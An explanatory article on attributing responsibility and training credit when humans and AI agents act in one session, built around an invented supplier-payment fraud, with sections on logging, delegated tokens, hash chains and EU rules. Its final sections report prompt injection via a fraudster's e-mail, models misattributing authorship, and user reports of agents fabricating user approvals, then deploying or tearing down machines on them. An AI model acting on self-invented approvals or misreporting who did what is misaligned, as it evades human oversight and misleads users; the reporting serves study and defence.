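# Attributing responsibility and training credit when humans and AI agents act in the same session

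## What is a mixed trajectory, and why does it matter who took each step?

An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. People can usually join in while it works by approving a command, changing a file, or taking the mouse and finishing a step themselves. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of what the participants in one session observed and did, from the task to the outcome. In a *mixed trajectory*, a human took some of the steps and the agent took the rest. Companies may need such a record to work out who is responsible for a mistake, and developers may use it to train the next model. Both need to know who took each step, which is often hard to establish.

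### A payment to a supplier

A human in a small company's accounts department asks an agent to pay a supplier $10,000 through the browser. The session has five steps.

1. The agent reads the invoice and an e-mail that gives new bank details for the supplier.
2. The agent enters the new details in the payment form without checking them.
3. The agent asks the human to take over the browser, log in and confirm.
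4. The human logs in and clicks Confirm.
5. The agent files the receipt.

The e-mail came from a fraudster, and the $10,000 is gone. In past sessions, this human caught wrong bank details 30% of the time, but missed the error here.

In a repaired version of the session, steps 1 to 3 are the same, but at step 4 the human notices that the account is not the supplier's usual one, corrects the details and then confirms. The supplier gets its money and the agent files the receipt. The agent behaves identically in both versions.

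The session is invented, but its parts are ordinary. The fraud is a case of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a business contact to redirect a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put losses from it at $3 billion for 2025. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists reconciling invoices among the jobs a user can give the agent, which pauses for sign-in and is designed to request confirmation before a payment. The agent in Chrome may ask the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. This division of labour is fairly recent. In July 2025, OpenAI was training its agent to refuse bank transfers altogether, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

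Mixed sessions are also easy to find. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each carry out 20 web tasks alongside an agent and recorded who took each step. Their totals of 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps would make the human share about a third, but their per-session averages imply closer to a sixth (1.6 human steps out of 8.7 on the set tasks, and 0.9 out of 7.0 on tasks the participants chose). People stepped in to correct errors, to enforce preferences they had not stated, and to get the agent past things it handled badly, such as drop-down menus and captchas.

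### How a session becomes a training signal

A *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An agent's policy is its trained model. At step 2, the possible actions include typing in the new details, looking up the account used for earlier payments, and asking the human whether she knew about the change. The model assigns each a probability, and the agent's action is sampled from those probabilities. Training changes them. Guo and colleagues treat the human's behaviour as a second policy, which is useful even though nobody is training her or can inspect her probabilities. The 30% is an estimate of one of her probabilities.

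To train the model, developers need a *reward*, a number that measures how well the session went. The simplest kind is an *outcome reward*, a single score given to the whole trajectory when it ends. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on training agents over long tasks, uses the common version, which is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it did not. The session with the loss scores 0 and the repaired one scores 1.

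*Credit assignment* means deciding how much to strengthen or weaken each step based on the final result. Zhang (2026) explains why this gets hard for agents in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the methods. Agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and the crudest methods treat every step alike, so one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In the payment session, reading the invoice and filing the receipt were both fine, but they get the same 0 as the unchecked entry at step 2. In the repaired session, the unchecked entry gets the same 1 as the other steps.

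Most methods use an action's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse it turned out than expected in that situation. Just before step 4, the form contains the false details and the human is at the keyboard. For anyone who knows the details are false, the expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. If she clicks Confirm, the reward is 0, so the advantage of her action is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. If she corrects the details, the reward is 1, so the advantage is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7.

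Those numbers apply to her action, and assigning them to the agent during training causes problems. One widespread approach, which *TRCA* also describes, runs the same task several times and compares each trajectory's score with the others in the group. Suppose the agent does exactly the same thing in ten payment sessions, and the human catches the false details in three. The average score is 0.3, so three sessions get +0.7 and seven get −0.3. If the method spreads these values over the agent's steps, it strengthens the unchecked entry three times and weakens it seven times, and the amounts cancel (3 × 0.7 = 7 × 0.3). The agent's mistake goes uncorrected, even though it occurred in every session, because all the variation in the scores came from the human.

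The *harness* is the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and writes the log. When the model produces an instruction to click, the harness performs the click. At step 3 the harness pauses the model and gives the human control of the browser, and at step 5 it builds the model's next input from whatever it kept from the time the human had control. If the harness never marked the human's steps, no method of credit assignment can distinguish them from the model's.

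### How a human gets into the record

An **instruction** is the easiest kind of human intervention to attribute. The human types a request or a correction, the log records the words as hers, and the actions that follow are still the agent's. But people don't always give instructions, even when they can. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of people sharing a design workspace with an agent, found that how users intervened depended partly on what they expected to work. They gave verbal feedback if they thought it would be enough, worked on the design directly if they thought that would help the agent succeed, and stopped the agent if they thought it could not do the task.

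An **approval** adds a decision to the record without adding an action. The agent proposes a step, the human accepts it, and the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (Filipino for "release notes", 2026) announces a shopping feature in which the user reviews the merchant, items and total, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and the agent pays. But an approval in the log is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

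With an **edit**, the human changes the shared work itself, such as a line in a file or a field in the payment form. The record may contain only the changed state. The next time the agent reads the form, the account number is different, and unless the harness logged the change as the human's, it could be mistaken for the agent's own work or something the website did. Some edits, such as the correction in the repaired session, are also *overrides*, meaning that the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose because a human replaced or blocked it.

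A **takeover** goes further, because *control authority* (who is choosing the actions at a given moment) passes to the human for a while. This often leaves a gap in the record. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product the company has since retired, explains that the system captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which kept passwords out of the record. Under that design, the log of the payment session would show the form before step 4 and the bank's receipt page after it, but not the click that moved $10,000 or any correction she made first.

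Last, the human can do something **outside the session** at the agent's request, such as ringing the supplier or approving the transfer in a banking app on her phone. The log holds only the request and perhaps her reply. If she types "done", nobody reading the log can tell whether she rang the number on last year's contract or the one in the fraudster's e-mail.

It also matters who started the takeover. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, separates takeovers that the human begins from assistance that the agent requests through a special tool, giving its reason and the exact help it wants. Such a request is a *hand-off*, a step in which the agent asks a human for an action, a decision or an approval. Step 3 of the payment session is a hand-off, and step 4 is the takeover that follows. Even when the human does everything after the request, the request itself is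 the agent's action, and training can make it more or less likely. Google's help page lists needless takeover requests among the mistakes its agent may make. It is an open question whether these are simple errors or whether agents can learn to hand off the steps that might go wrong.

### Four questions inside "who did it?"

People who ask who made the payment may want to know who *executed* the step, who *chose* it, who *authorised* it, or whose conduct *made the difference* to the outcome. The answers are mostly the same when one person does a job alone, but they can differ in a mixed trajectory.

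Execution is the easiest to log, but it can be a poor guide to who made the choice. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, though the exact shares deserve some caution because they rest on a model's judgements. A log of who ran the commands would attribute nearly all of that work to the agent and miss most of the planning. In the payment session, such a log would instead point to the human, who executed a payment to an account that the agent had picked.

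The scope of an authorisation can be unclear. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes a similar case, in which a very small business lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000 and hidden text in one of them supplies a fraudster's bank details. The commentary distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified details from discretion to select recipients, and notes that UK rules are unclear on which of these a customer grants when setting up an agent. No human approves the payment in that case. In the payment session a human does, but she believes she is paying the supplier, so her approval does not clearly settle whether the payment was authorised.

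Whose conduct made the difference depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and no log contains that.

| | The lost payment | The repaired payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who executed it? | The human | The human |
| Who chose it? | The agent chose the account, the human chose to go ahead | The human |
| Who authorised it? | The human, though perhaps only as a payment to the real supplier | The human |
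| Whose conduct made the difference? | The agent's and the human's, on top of the fraudster's | The human's |

Responsibility is harder to assign in the bottom row of the middle column. A check at step 2 could have stopped the fraud. So could a careful look by the human at step 4, but her record suggests she would have managed that only three times in ten, and an agent that relies on her is relying on those odds. There are separate methods for deciding how to split the $10,000 between the agent and the human.

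Wrong labels harm different people in different ways. An auditor who sees the whole session under the human's login will blame her for a careless click, and the company will send her on a fraud-awareness course while the agent keeps entering unchecked bank details. A training pipeline that treats the repaired session as the agent's own work will credit the model with a correction it never made, and will also reinforce the unchecked entry. The human may also have to bear the financial loss. Google tells users that they are responsible for the agent's actions during a task, including its mistakes, and in the UK, as RUSI explains, getting money back from a bank can depend on whether the payer consented to the payment. If the log merges her steps with the agent's, she has no way to show that she didn't choose the account number.

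## How can a record show which steps were the human's and which the agent's?

*Provenance* is recorded evidence of who or what took an action or produced a piece of work, and on whose authority. The harness's log can supply some of it, and the websites and services that the agent uses also keep logs. Those logs often record the agent's actions as the human's, because the agent worked under her login.

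### Why the agent's actions appear under the user's name

When the human logs in at step 4 of the payment session, the payment site sends her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request to identify her account. The agent works in the same browser, so if it downloads the receipt at step 5, its request includes her cookie, and the site logs the download under her name, along with the confirmation she clicked herself. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps the user signed in for future tasks until the login expires, so a site could keep logging the agent's actions as hers long after she last used the browser herself.

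The same thing happens when an agent calls a service's programming interface instead of using the browser. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post from a company that sells login software, describes agents that use access tokens issued in a user's name. Anyone who reads the service's log will think the user took the agent's actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, part of Amazon's guidance for running agents on its cloud, lists reusing human credentials as a mistake for this reason. It also warns against letting several agents share one account, since nobody can tell which agent acted.

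### Giving the agent its own identity

The simplest solution is to give the agent its own account. AWS recommends giving each type of agent its own named role, tagging it as an agent, and blocking it from switching into roles meant for people. An administrator can then search the logs for everything that role did. In the payment session, the company could give the agent a payment software account that can prepare payments but not release them. The log would show the agent entering the bank details and the human confirming.

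A separate account doesn't record who the agent was working for. If twelve people in the department use the same agent, its name in the log doesn't tell an auditor whose request led to the payment. Delegated tokens fix this by naming both parties. They build on OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one program access to another without handing over a password. The program receives a token, a digitally signed piece of text, and presents it with each request. RFC 8693, a 2020 extension to OAuth, defines a field called `act`, for "actor". A decoded token for the payment session might contain this:

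```json
{
  "sub": "human-17",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" },
  "aud": "payments.example",
  "scope": "payments:prepare"
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the `sub` inside `act` is the agent. The `aud` field names the service that should accept the token, and `scope` limits what the agent may do there. If the payment agent passed the job to a second agent, the new token would have the second agent in `act`, with the payment agent in another `act` nested inside that one. RFC 8693 contrasts this delegation with impersonation, in which the token names only the user and the service can't tell that anyone else is involved.

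Developers differ on which field identifies the user and which identifies the agent. In one pattern that AWS describes, `sub` identifies the agent and `onBehalfOf` identifies the user. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that the user is the `sub` of any token issued for the job, but their sample token has the agent there, though they call the sample's field names placeholders. An auditor who assumes the wrong convention will swap the human and the agent in every entry.

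Another weakness of tokens is that anyone who copies an ordinary one can use it. Signed web requests give better evidence of where a request came from. Under RFC 9421, a 2024 standard, the sending software uses a private key to sign chosen parts of the request, such as the address and a fingerprint of the content. The website checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes an account number in the content on the way, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails.

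But a signature identifies software, and during a takeover the human and the agent use the same software. If a cloud browser signs everything it sends, the request from the human's click on Confirm carries the agent's signature, and a site that relies on signatures will log the click as the agent's. A site that relies on the login instead will attribute the agent's actions to the human. An accurate record needs to show who controlled the browser at the time, and only the harness has that information.

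One solution is to move the human's decision out of the browser. Auth0 describes a flow in which the agent's server requests permission for one sensitive action, the user gets a prompt on her phone, and the agent receives a token only if she approves. The log then has one entry for the request and another for her answer or the request's expiry. In the payment session, she would approve the $10,000 payment on her phone and the agent would make it. The log would clearly show who did each, though she could still approve the payment as carelessly as she did when she clicked Confirm.

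### A log for the payment session

A harness could write one record per action, with seven fields. The *requester* asked for the step, the *chooser* selected the action, the *approver* permitted it and the *executor* carried it out. A separate field records *control authority*. The *intended action* is what the agent chose or asked for, and the *executed action* is what happened.

| Field | Step 2: bank details | Step 4, lost payment | Step 4, repaired payment | Question it helps to answer |
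|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Human | Agent | Agent | Who authorised it? |
| Chooser | Agent | Human, with the account from step 2 | Human | Who chose it? |
| Approver | None | Human | Human | Who authorised it? |
| Executor | Agent | Human | Human | Who executed it? |
| Control authority | Agent | Human | Human | Who executed it? |
| Intended action | Enter the new details | Confirm payment to the new account | Confirm payment to the new account | Who chose it? |
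| Executed action | Enter the new details | Confirm payment to the new account | Correct the account, then confirm | Who executed it, and who chose it? |

The requester changes from the human to the agent between steps 2 and 4, which marks step 4 as the result of a hand-off. In the repaired payment, the intended and executed actions differ, which marks an override. Both actions also matter for training, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from an action it never took. Control authority is a useful check on the executor label. If the log shows the agent clicking while the human had control, either the agent's click was delayed or one of the labels is wrong.

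The chooser field for the lost payment needs its reference back to step 2, because "human" alone would suggest that she picked the account. Along with the approver's name, the harness should save what was on the screen when she approved. Her approval means more if the screen showed the account number with a warning that it was new than if it showed only the supplier's name and the amount.

No field in a log can establish whose conduct made the difference, but accurate logs of past sessions help people estimate it. If those logs had credited this human's corrections to the agent, nobody could have estimated that she catches wrong bank details 30% of the time.

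Several people have proposed standard formats for logs like this to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including the two RFCs above. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an overall design in which users, agents and services each keep records, linked by a shared identifier. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a format for the agent's own actions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers the conversation, and *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log that its operator signs. All four are drafts rather than standards. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and each version expires after at most six months.

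| Draft | Date of version | This version expires |
|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | 7 September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |
| Sharif | 19 August 2026 | 19 February 2027 |
| Hood | May 2026 | 27 November 2026 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | February 2026 | 29 August 2026 |

Kühlewind and Birkholz's design suits mixed trajectories fairly well. Each sample action record has an `actor`, with a type such as "agent" or "user", and an `on_behalf_of` field. When a user approves something, a separate record lists the user as the actor and shows the agent's permissions before and after the approval. In the payment session, that record would show the user extending the agent's permission from preparing payments to releasing them. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want an agreed vocabulary for telling humans apart from agents, tools and services, but they don't give a sample record for a takeover.

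Sharif's format has a bigger gap, because all seven of its action types describe something the agent does or something that happens to it. Step 3 would be an "escalation", with a reason and the person who receives it, but there is no type for step 4. An optional field for human overrides holds the action the agent would otherwise have taken, which fits the repaired payment well. In the lost payment, though, she did what the agent asked, so there was no override, and the click that sent the $10,000 has no obvious place in the log. No human appears in the sample log that came with Sharif's first version, where an agent screens a £500 payment against a sanctions list, approves it with a confidence of 0.97 and sends it, all in 1.2 seconds.

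One of Sharif's rules would help with the payment session. In high-risk systems, the log must include a record made before a payment, showing the decision to allow it, and another made afterwards, showing the result. Sharif argues that a record written afterwards can't prove that a check took place beforehand. In step 4, the first record could also show what was in the form when the human took control.

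### How hash-chaining makes later changes visible

Somebody might want to change a log once money has gone missing. Hash-chaining makes that harder to hide. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the record gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record contains the fingerprint of the one before. Sharif gives the formula as

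prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS puts the previous record in a standard layout, so the same content always produces the same text. SHA-256 hashes that text, and "hex" converts the hash to 64 characters.

Suppose the payment log has five records, one for each step, and somebody at the company that makes the agent changes the chooser in record 2 from "agent" to "human". Record 3 still contains the fingerprint of the original record 2, so an auditor who recalculates record 2's fingerprint will find that it doesn't match. To hide the change, that person has to put the new fingerprint in record 3. That alters record 3, so record 4 needs a new fingerprint too, and then so does record 5.

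Someone who controls the whole log can still change a record, since a computer can rebuild the chain almost instantly. The last record is even easier to change because no later record contains its fingerprint. Sharif therefore recommends keeping a fingerprint of the session in a separate system that only accepts additions. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records with an outside service, which issues a receipt for each one. The company then couldn't produce a different version without contradicting the receipts.

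A chain also preserves any mistake made when the record is first written. If the harness credits the agent with the human's correction, every fingerprint will still match, so it matters who does the recording. In Hood's draft, the log's operator signs the entries with a key that the agent doesn't have, so the agent can't forge its own history. Sharif lets agents with weakly verified identities keep their own logs but recommends an independent recorder for the rest, arguing that such a recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. This seems too optimistic, because if the agent's maker runs the recorder, it has an obvious interest in whether a $10,000 mistake is attributed to the agent or the human.

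Records from a third party are a better check. A bank, for example, keeps its own entry for the time of a payment and the receiving account, and neither the human nor the agent's maker can edit it. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on comparing against such records, and they accept that this fails if the service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude.

### The gap during a takeover

None of these formats helps if the harness stops recording when the human takes over. OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent, for example, captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. OpenAI's compliance logs for business customers contained the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer. An employer relying on those logs to review the payment session would have found neither the agent's entry of the bank details nor the human's click.

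Stopping the screenshots made sense because they stayed in the user's history until she deleted them, and some OpenAI staff and contractors could look at them, for example to investigate abuse. A full recording of step 4 would have put her password, a security code and perhaps the company's bank balance in that history.

OpenAI's newer cloud browser partly separates entering a password from deciding to pay. The user types her password into a secure sign-in form, which sends it directly to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The request to confirm a payment is meant to appear in the chat, which would put her decision in the conversation. She can still take over the browser through a link, and OpenAI's help page doesn't cover whether the system records what she does there.

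OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in. If both can also fill in the same form, the harness has to record who filled in each field as well as who had control at each time. Google's agent in Chrome may hand control to the user at the final step of a transaction, so any gap in its records would occur at the same point as in the payment session.

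A harness could close much of the gap without recording everything:

- **Log the boundaries.** The harness notes who asked for the takeover, when it began and when it ended, much as some vehicle data recorders note when automated driving was on. If the human had control from 14:01 to 14:04 and the bank received the payment at 14:03, the click was almost certainly hers.
- **Log what changed.** The harness compares the form before and after the takeover and records only whether each field is different. "Account number: unchanged" describes the lost payment and "account number: changed" describes the repaired one. Since the form disappears after she clicks Confirm, the harness has to make the comparison just before the browser submits it, or use the account number on the receipt.
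- **Log actions without their content.** An entry such as "typed in the password field" or "clicked Confirm" gives the order of events and keeps the secrets out.

Replacing sensitive values with their hashes does not reliably hide short ones. Sharif requires this for inputs and outputs and writes that nobody can reverse the hash. That is true in practice for a long document, but an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary laptop could hash them all within minutes to find the match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

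Even with all of this, the log can't show whether she paid attention. If she took over for three minutes and left the account number unchanged, she may never have looked at it, or she may have compared it carefully with the fraudster's e-mail.

### When both have edited the same file

In software development, the human and the agent often change the same piece of work, so a log of separate steps doesn't answer who wrote a given line. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a format for recording this. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published it in January 2026, and it is still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. It assigns one of four labels to a range of lines:

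- *human*, for code that a person wrote directly
- *ai*, for code that a model generated
- *mixed*, for AI output that a human edited or human code that an AI edited
- *unknown*, when nobody can determine the origin

Each range can also include the model's name, a link to the conversation that produced the code, and a content hash, which is a fingerprint of those lines. The hash can be used to recognise the lines if someone later moves them to another file.

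The format relies on version control, the software programmers use to save successive revisions of their work. To find out where a line came from, a reader first uses the "blame" command to find the revision that last changed it. She then looks up the trace record for that revision and file, and finds the range that contains the line, which leads her to the conversation.

Suppose that after the fraud, the company asks a coding agent for a function that compares the bank details on each invoice with the supplier's usual ones. The agent writes 20 lines, from line 10 to line 29. If the details don't match, its version displays a warning and lets the payment continue. A human programmer changes lines 15 to 17 so that the function blocks the payment instead. If she does this before anyone saves a revision, the tool could record the ranges like this:

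```json
"ranges": [
  { "start_line": 10, "end_line": 14, "contributor": { "type": "ai" } },
  { "start_line": 15, "end_line": 17, "contributor": { "type": "mixed" } },
  { "start_line": 18, "end_line": 29, "contributor": { "type": "ai" } }
]
```

It could also label all 20 lines "mixed", which the format allows. This choice can greatly change statistics on how much code AI wrote. If "mixed" counts as AI, the AI share of the function is 100% either way. If it doesn't, the share is 85% (17 of 20 lines) with the three separate ranges and 0% with the single mixed range.

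The single label "mixed" also omits most of what an investigator would want to know. It doesn't distinguish a human correcting an agent from an agent rewriting a human's code, or a renamed variable from a reversed decision. If the function later blocks a genuine payment and the supplier complains, the label won't show that blocking was the human's idea. For training, the useful material is the pair of versions, the agent's three lines and the human's replacement, and the label preserves neither. If nobody saved a revision before the human made the change, the agent's original lines may survive only in the conversation.

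Saving the agent's version first solves that problem, but the blame command then attributes line 16 to the human's revision. If she typed the change in an ordinary editor, that revision has no trace record. The missing record might mean that a human wrote the line, or that an agent wrote it with a tool that doesn't support the format. If the content hash covers all 20 lines, it doesn't help, because it stops matching as soon as she changes three of them.

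Deletions are even harder to attribute. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but the ranges refer to lines that exist in the saved revision. If the programmer removed the agent's check altogether, no line would be left to label. Code that an agent writes indirectly, by running a script, counts as the agent's. To identify this code, Cursor suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. If a human saves a change to the same file while the script is running, this method will credit the agent with the human's work.

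The labels also describe who wrote the text, which can be very different from who made the decisions, as Anthropic found in its study of coding sessions. If the programmer had told the agent to block mismatched payments, the agent would have written the same three lines and they would be labeled "ai". A reader could learn that the idea was hers only from the linked conversation, if it still existed.

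### What record-keeping rules require

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log has to help identify risks and allow both the system's provider and the organisation using it to monitor how it works. The Act does not generally require the log to separate the human's steps from the system's. The log must identify the people who verified the results only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database.

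Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can override or stop them, but the ability to override a system doesn't show that anyone did. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must arrange competent human oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is poor proof of oversight. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name, what should trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

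These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Sharif's August draft still has the old date, and it attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Article 26. Official technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, the one on quality management.

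Paying suppliers isn't listed in Annex III, so these rules probably wouldn't cover the agent in the payment session, but financial rules might. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the US and the EU's payment services directive as examples of rules that require transactions to be attributable and authorised. They add that ordinary logs often contain little more than "payment executed", with no link to any approval.

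Even where Article 26 applies, the duty covers only logs under the organisation's control, according to *Article 26*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. A small company that rents its agent may never hold the detailed log of clicks and form entries, because the vendor stores it on its servers. The company's contract with the vendor may then determine whether it can find out who entered the account number.

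## Can a model tell its own steps from the user's?

A harness can keep a careful log of who controlled the browser, but the model doesn't normally read that log. It has only the input that the harness builds for it, so anything it later writes about who did what is an inference that may be wrong.

### How a session reaches the model

A language model's input is one long sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Markers called *role tags* divide it into messages. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists five roles: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for what the person types, *assistant* for the model's replies, a separate role for the model's reasoning before it replies, and *tool* for outside material such as web pages. The roles also carry authority, because developers train models to follow user text as instructions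 and to treat tool text as information.

Role tags began as a formatting trick. An early language model might respond to a question with another question, so people labeled the lines "User" and "Assistant" to get an answer. Developers later replaced those labels with special markers and added more roles as needed.

None of the five roles is meant for a human who takes over the agent's browser. In the payment session, the human's request is user text, and the agent's entry of the bank details is assistant text. Her click at step 4 may reach the model only as a screenshot of the receipt page, tagged as tool output. The model then has to infer from its own request at step 3 that she made the click.

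The model's reasons for its earlier steps may be missing too. Young (2026) notes on the forum LessWrong that many models lose their earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message, though recent Claude models keep it by default. A harness can also drop the reasoning by accident. Willison (2026) describes a March change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug also cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. If someone asks an agent that has lost its reasoning why it entered the new account number, it may have to make up a plausible reason.

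### Style can outweigh the tag

Ye and colleagues measured how well the tags work inside a model. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in all five tags in turn and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to estimate each token's role from these activations. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only from the differences the tags made to the activations.

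They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This fell to 83% without tags. When the researchers tagged the entire conversation as the user's, it was 85% again, and the probe gave only a 2% probability that the user had written the reasoning. The wording alone was enough to identify the text as reasoning, even when the tags contradicted it.

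The results were similar for user messages. Ye and colleagues put the user's messages from 200 real conversations under the tool tag. In four models, the probes still gave those messages a 76–88% probability of being the user's, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

A probe is indirect evidence of how a model treats a text, but its readings also predicted behaviour. Agents followed an instruction found in a web page 2% of the time when the probe's signal for user text was weakest, and 70% when it was strongest. The four models are fairly small (20 to 120 billion parameters), so larger ones may do better.

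In the payment session, the fraudster's e-mail reaches the model as tool output. If the e-mail is worded like a note from the human, the model may mistake it for one, and the agent could later report that she asked for the new account.

### Recognising its own messages

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed stylistic clues by writing 150 short, neutral descriptions without "I" or "you" and putting each one in an assistant, a user and a system message. They then compared the activations in 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The activations for the assistant version were clearly different from those for the other two in 13 of the models, but not in the other 12.

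The researchers also asked each model who had written the message. Seven models recognised the assistant messages as their own, by the fairly low standard of answering "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for those messages than for the others. All seven had the internal mark, but so did six other models that did not meet this standard. The researchers overwrote the part of the activations that carried the mark in six of the seven, and those models almost entirely stopped claiming the messages as their own.

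The models didn't need to have written the text themselves, so this tests whether they can read a label. Even that ability could depend on a small formatting detail. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.79 for assistant messages when they followed the empty reasoning block that its template normally inserts, but only 0.10 when Li and colleagues left the block out.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, especially since gpt-oss-20b appears in both studies and passed Li's test. Both sets of results can be right if the tag matters mostly when the wording gives no clue. Real sessions contain many such clues, so Ye's results probably describe them better.

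*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise their own writing by inserting text into the model's side of a conversation and asking the model whether it wrote that text. On simple questions of taste, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55–68%, depending on how the text was inserted, where guessing would score 50%. It never denied writing text that it had written. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of inserted reasoning, so it can do much better than its ordinary answers suggest.

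In coding sessions, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a session as their own if the code had worked. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "not me", even for most of its own successful sessions. An agent with Gemini's tendency might claim the payment that the human repaired and disown the one that was lost.

### Agents that answered their own questions

Several users have reported that an agent treated its own words as the user's. The programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst typos. According to Dwyer's *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), it listed them, wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos in it. When he asked what had happened, it replied "Ha, no that was your message!" Another time, it asked whether to continue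 a search for flights and then told itself that it had done enough.

Dwyer's April follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), added cases from other people. In one, Claude told itself to "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a machine with an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. Young saw Claude Code, while monitoring training runs unattended, write itself messages that began with "Human" and change its monitoring to follow them. In a case from a user who replied to Young, Claude approved its own proposal to save some code, but when the user objected, it agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it would disregard it.

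These are individual reports, often supported only by screenshots, and they don't show how common the problem is. The cause is disputed. Dwyer first blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling Claude's internal messages as his. He became less sure after readers described the same thing with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Some people who replied to Young suspected that the model might lose track of the tags and continue writing the user's side of the conversation. Ye's results make it plausible that the model would then mistake the message for the user's, because "Please deploy" is worded like a user's message, though Ye's tests didn't include Claude.

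In at least one case, the software and the model were both at fault. In May 2026, someone using Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor's coding tool reported messages such as "I choose B" that they had never sent. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The software was wrongly prompting the model to continue after replies that were already complete, and the model was copying tags from its input into its own output, where they looked like new user messages. Staff later said the first bug had become much rarer but they were still tracking the second.

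Anthropic does not appear to have answered Dwyer directly, but its release notes describe fixes for related problems. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. Those messages can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where classifiers approve actions in place of the user. In July, Anthropic began stating in background-task notices that no human input had occurred, to stop Claude from acting on approvals fabricated in the transcript. The July change matches the case from Young's thread, in which a notice that a background agent had finished arrived just after Claude's question, where the user's answer would normally be.

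Other changes follow the same principle. Messages from one agent to another don't count as human approval, according to *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026). In November, Anthropic stopped add-on scripts in its Cowork cloud sessions from replacing a user's answer to a question before Claude reads it.

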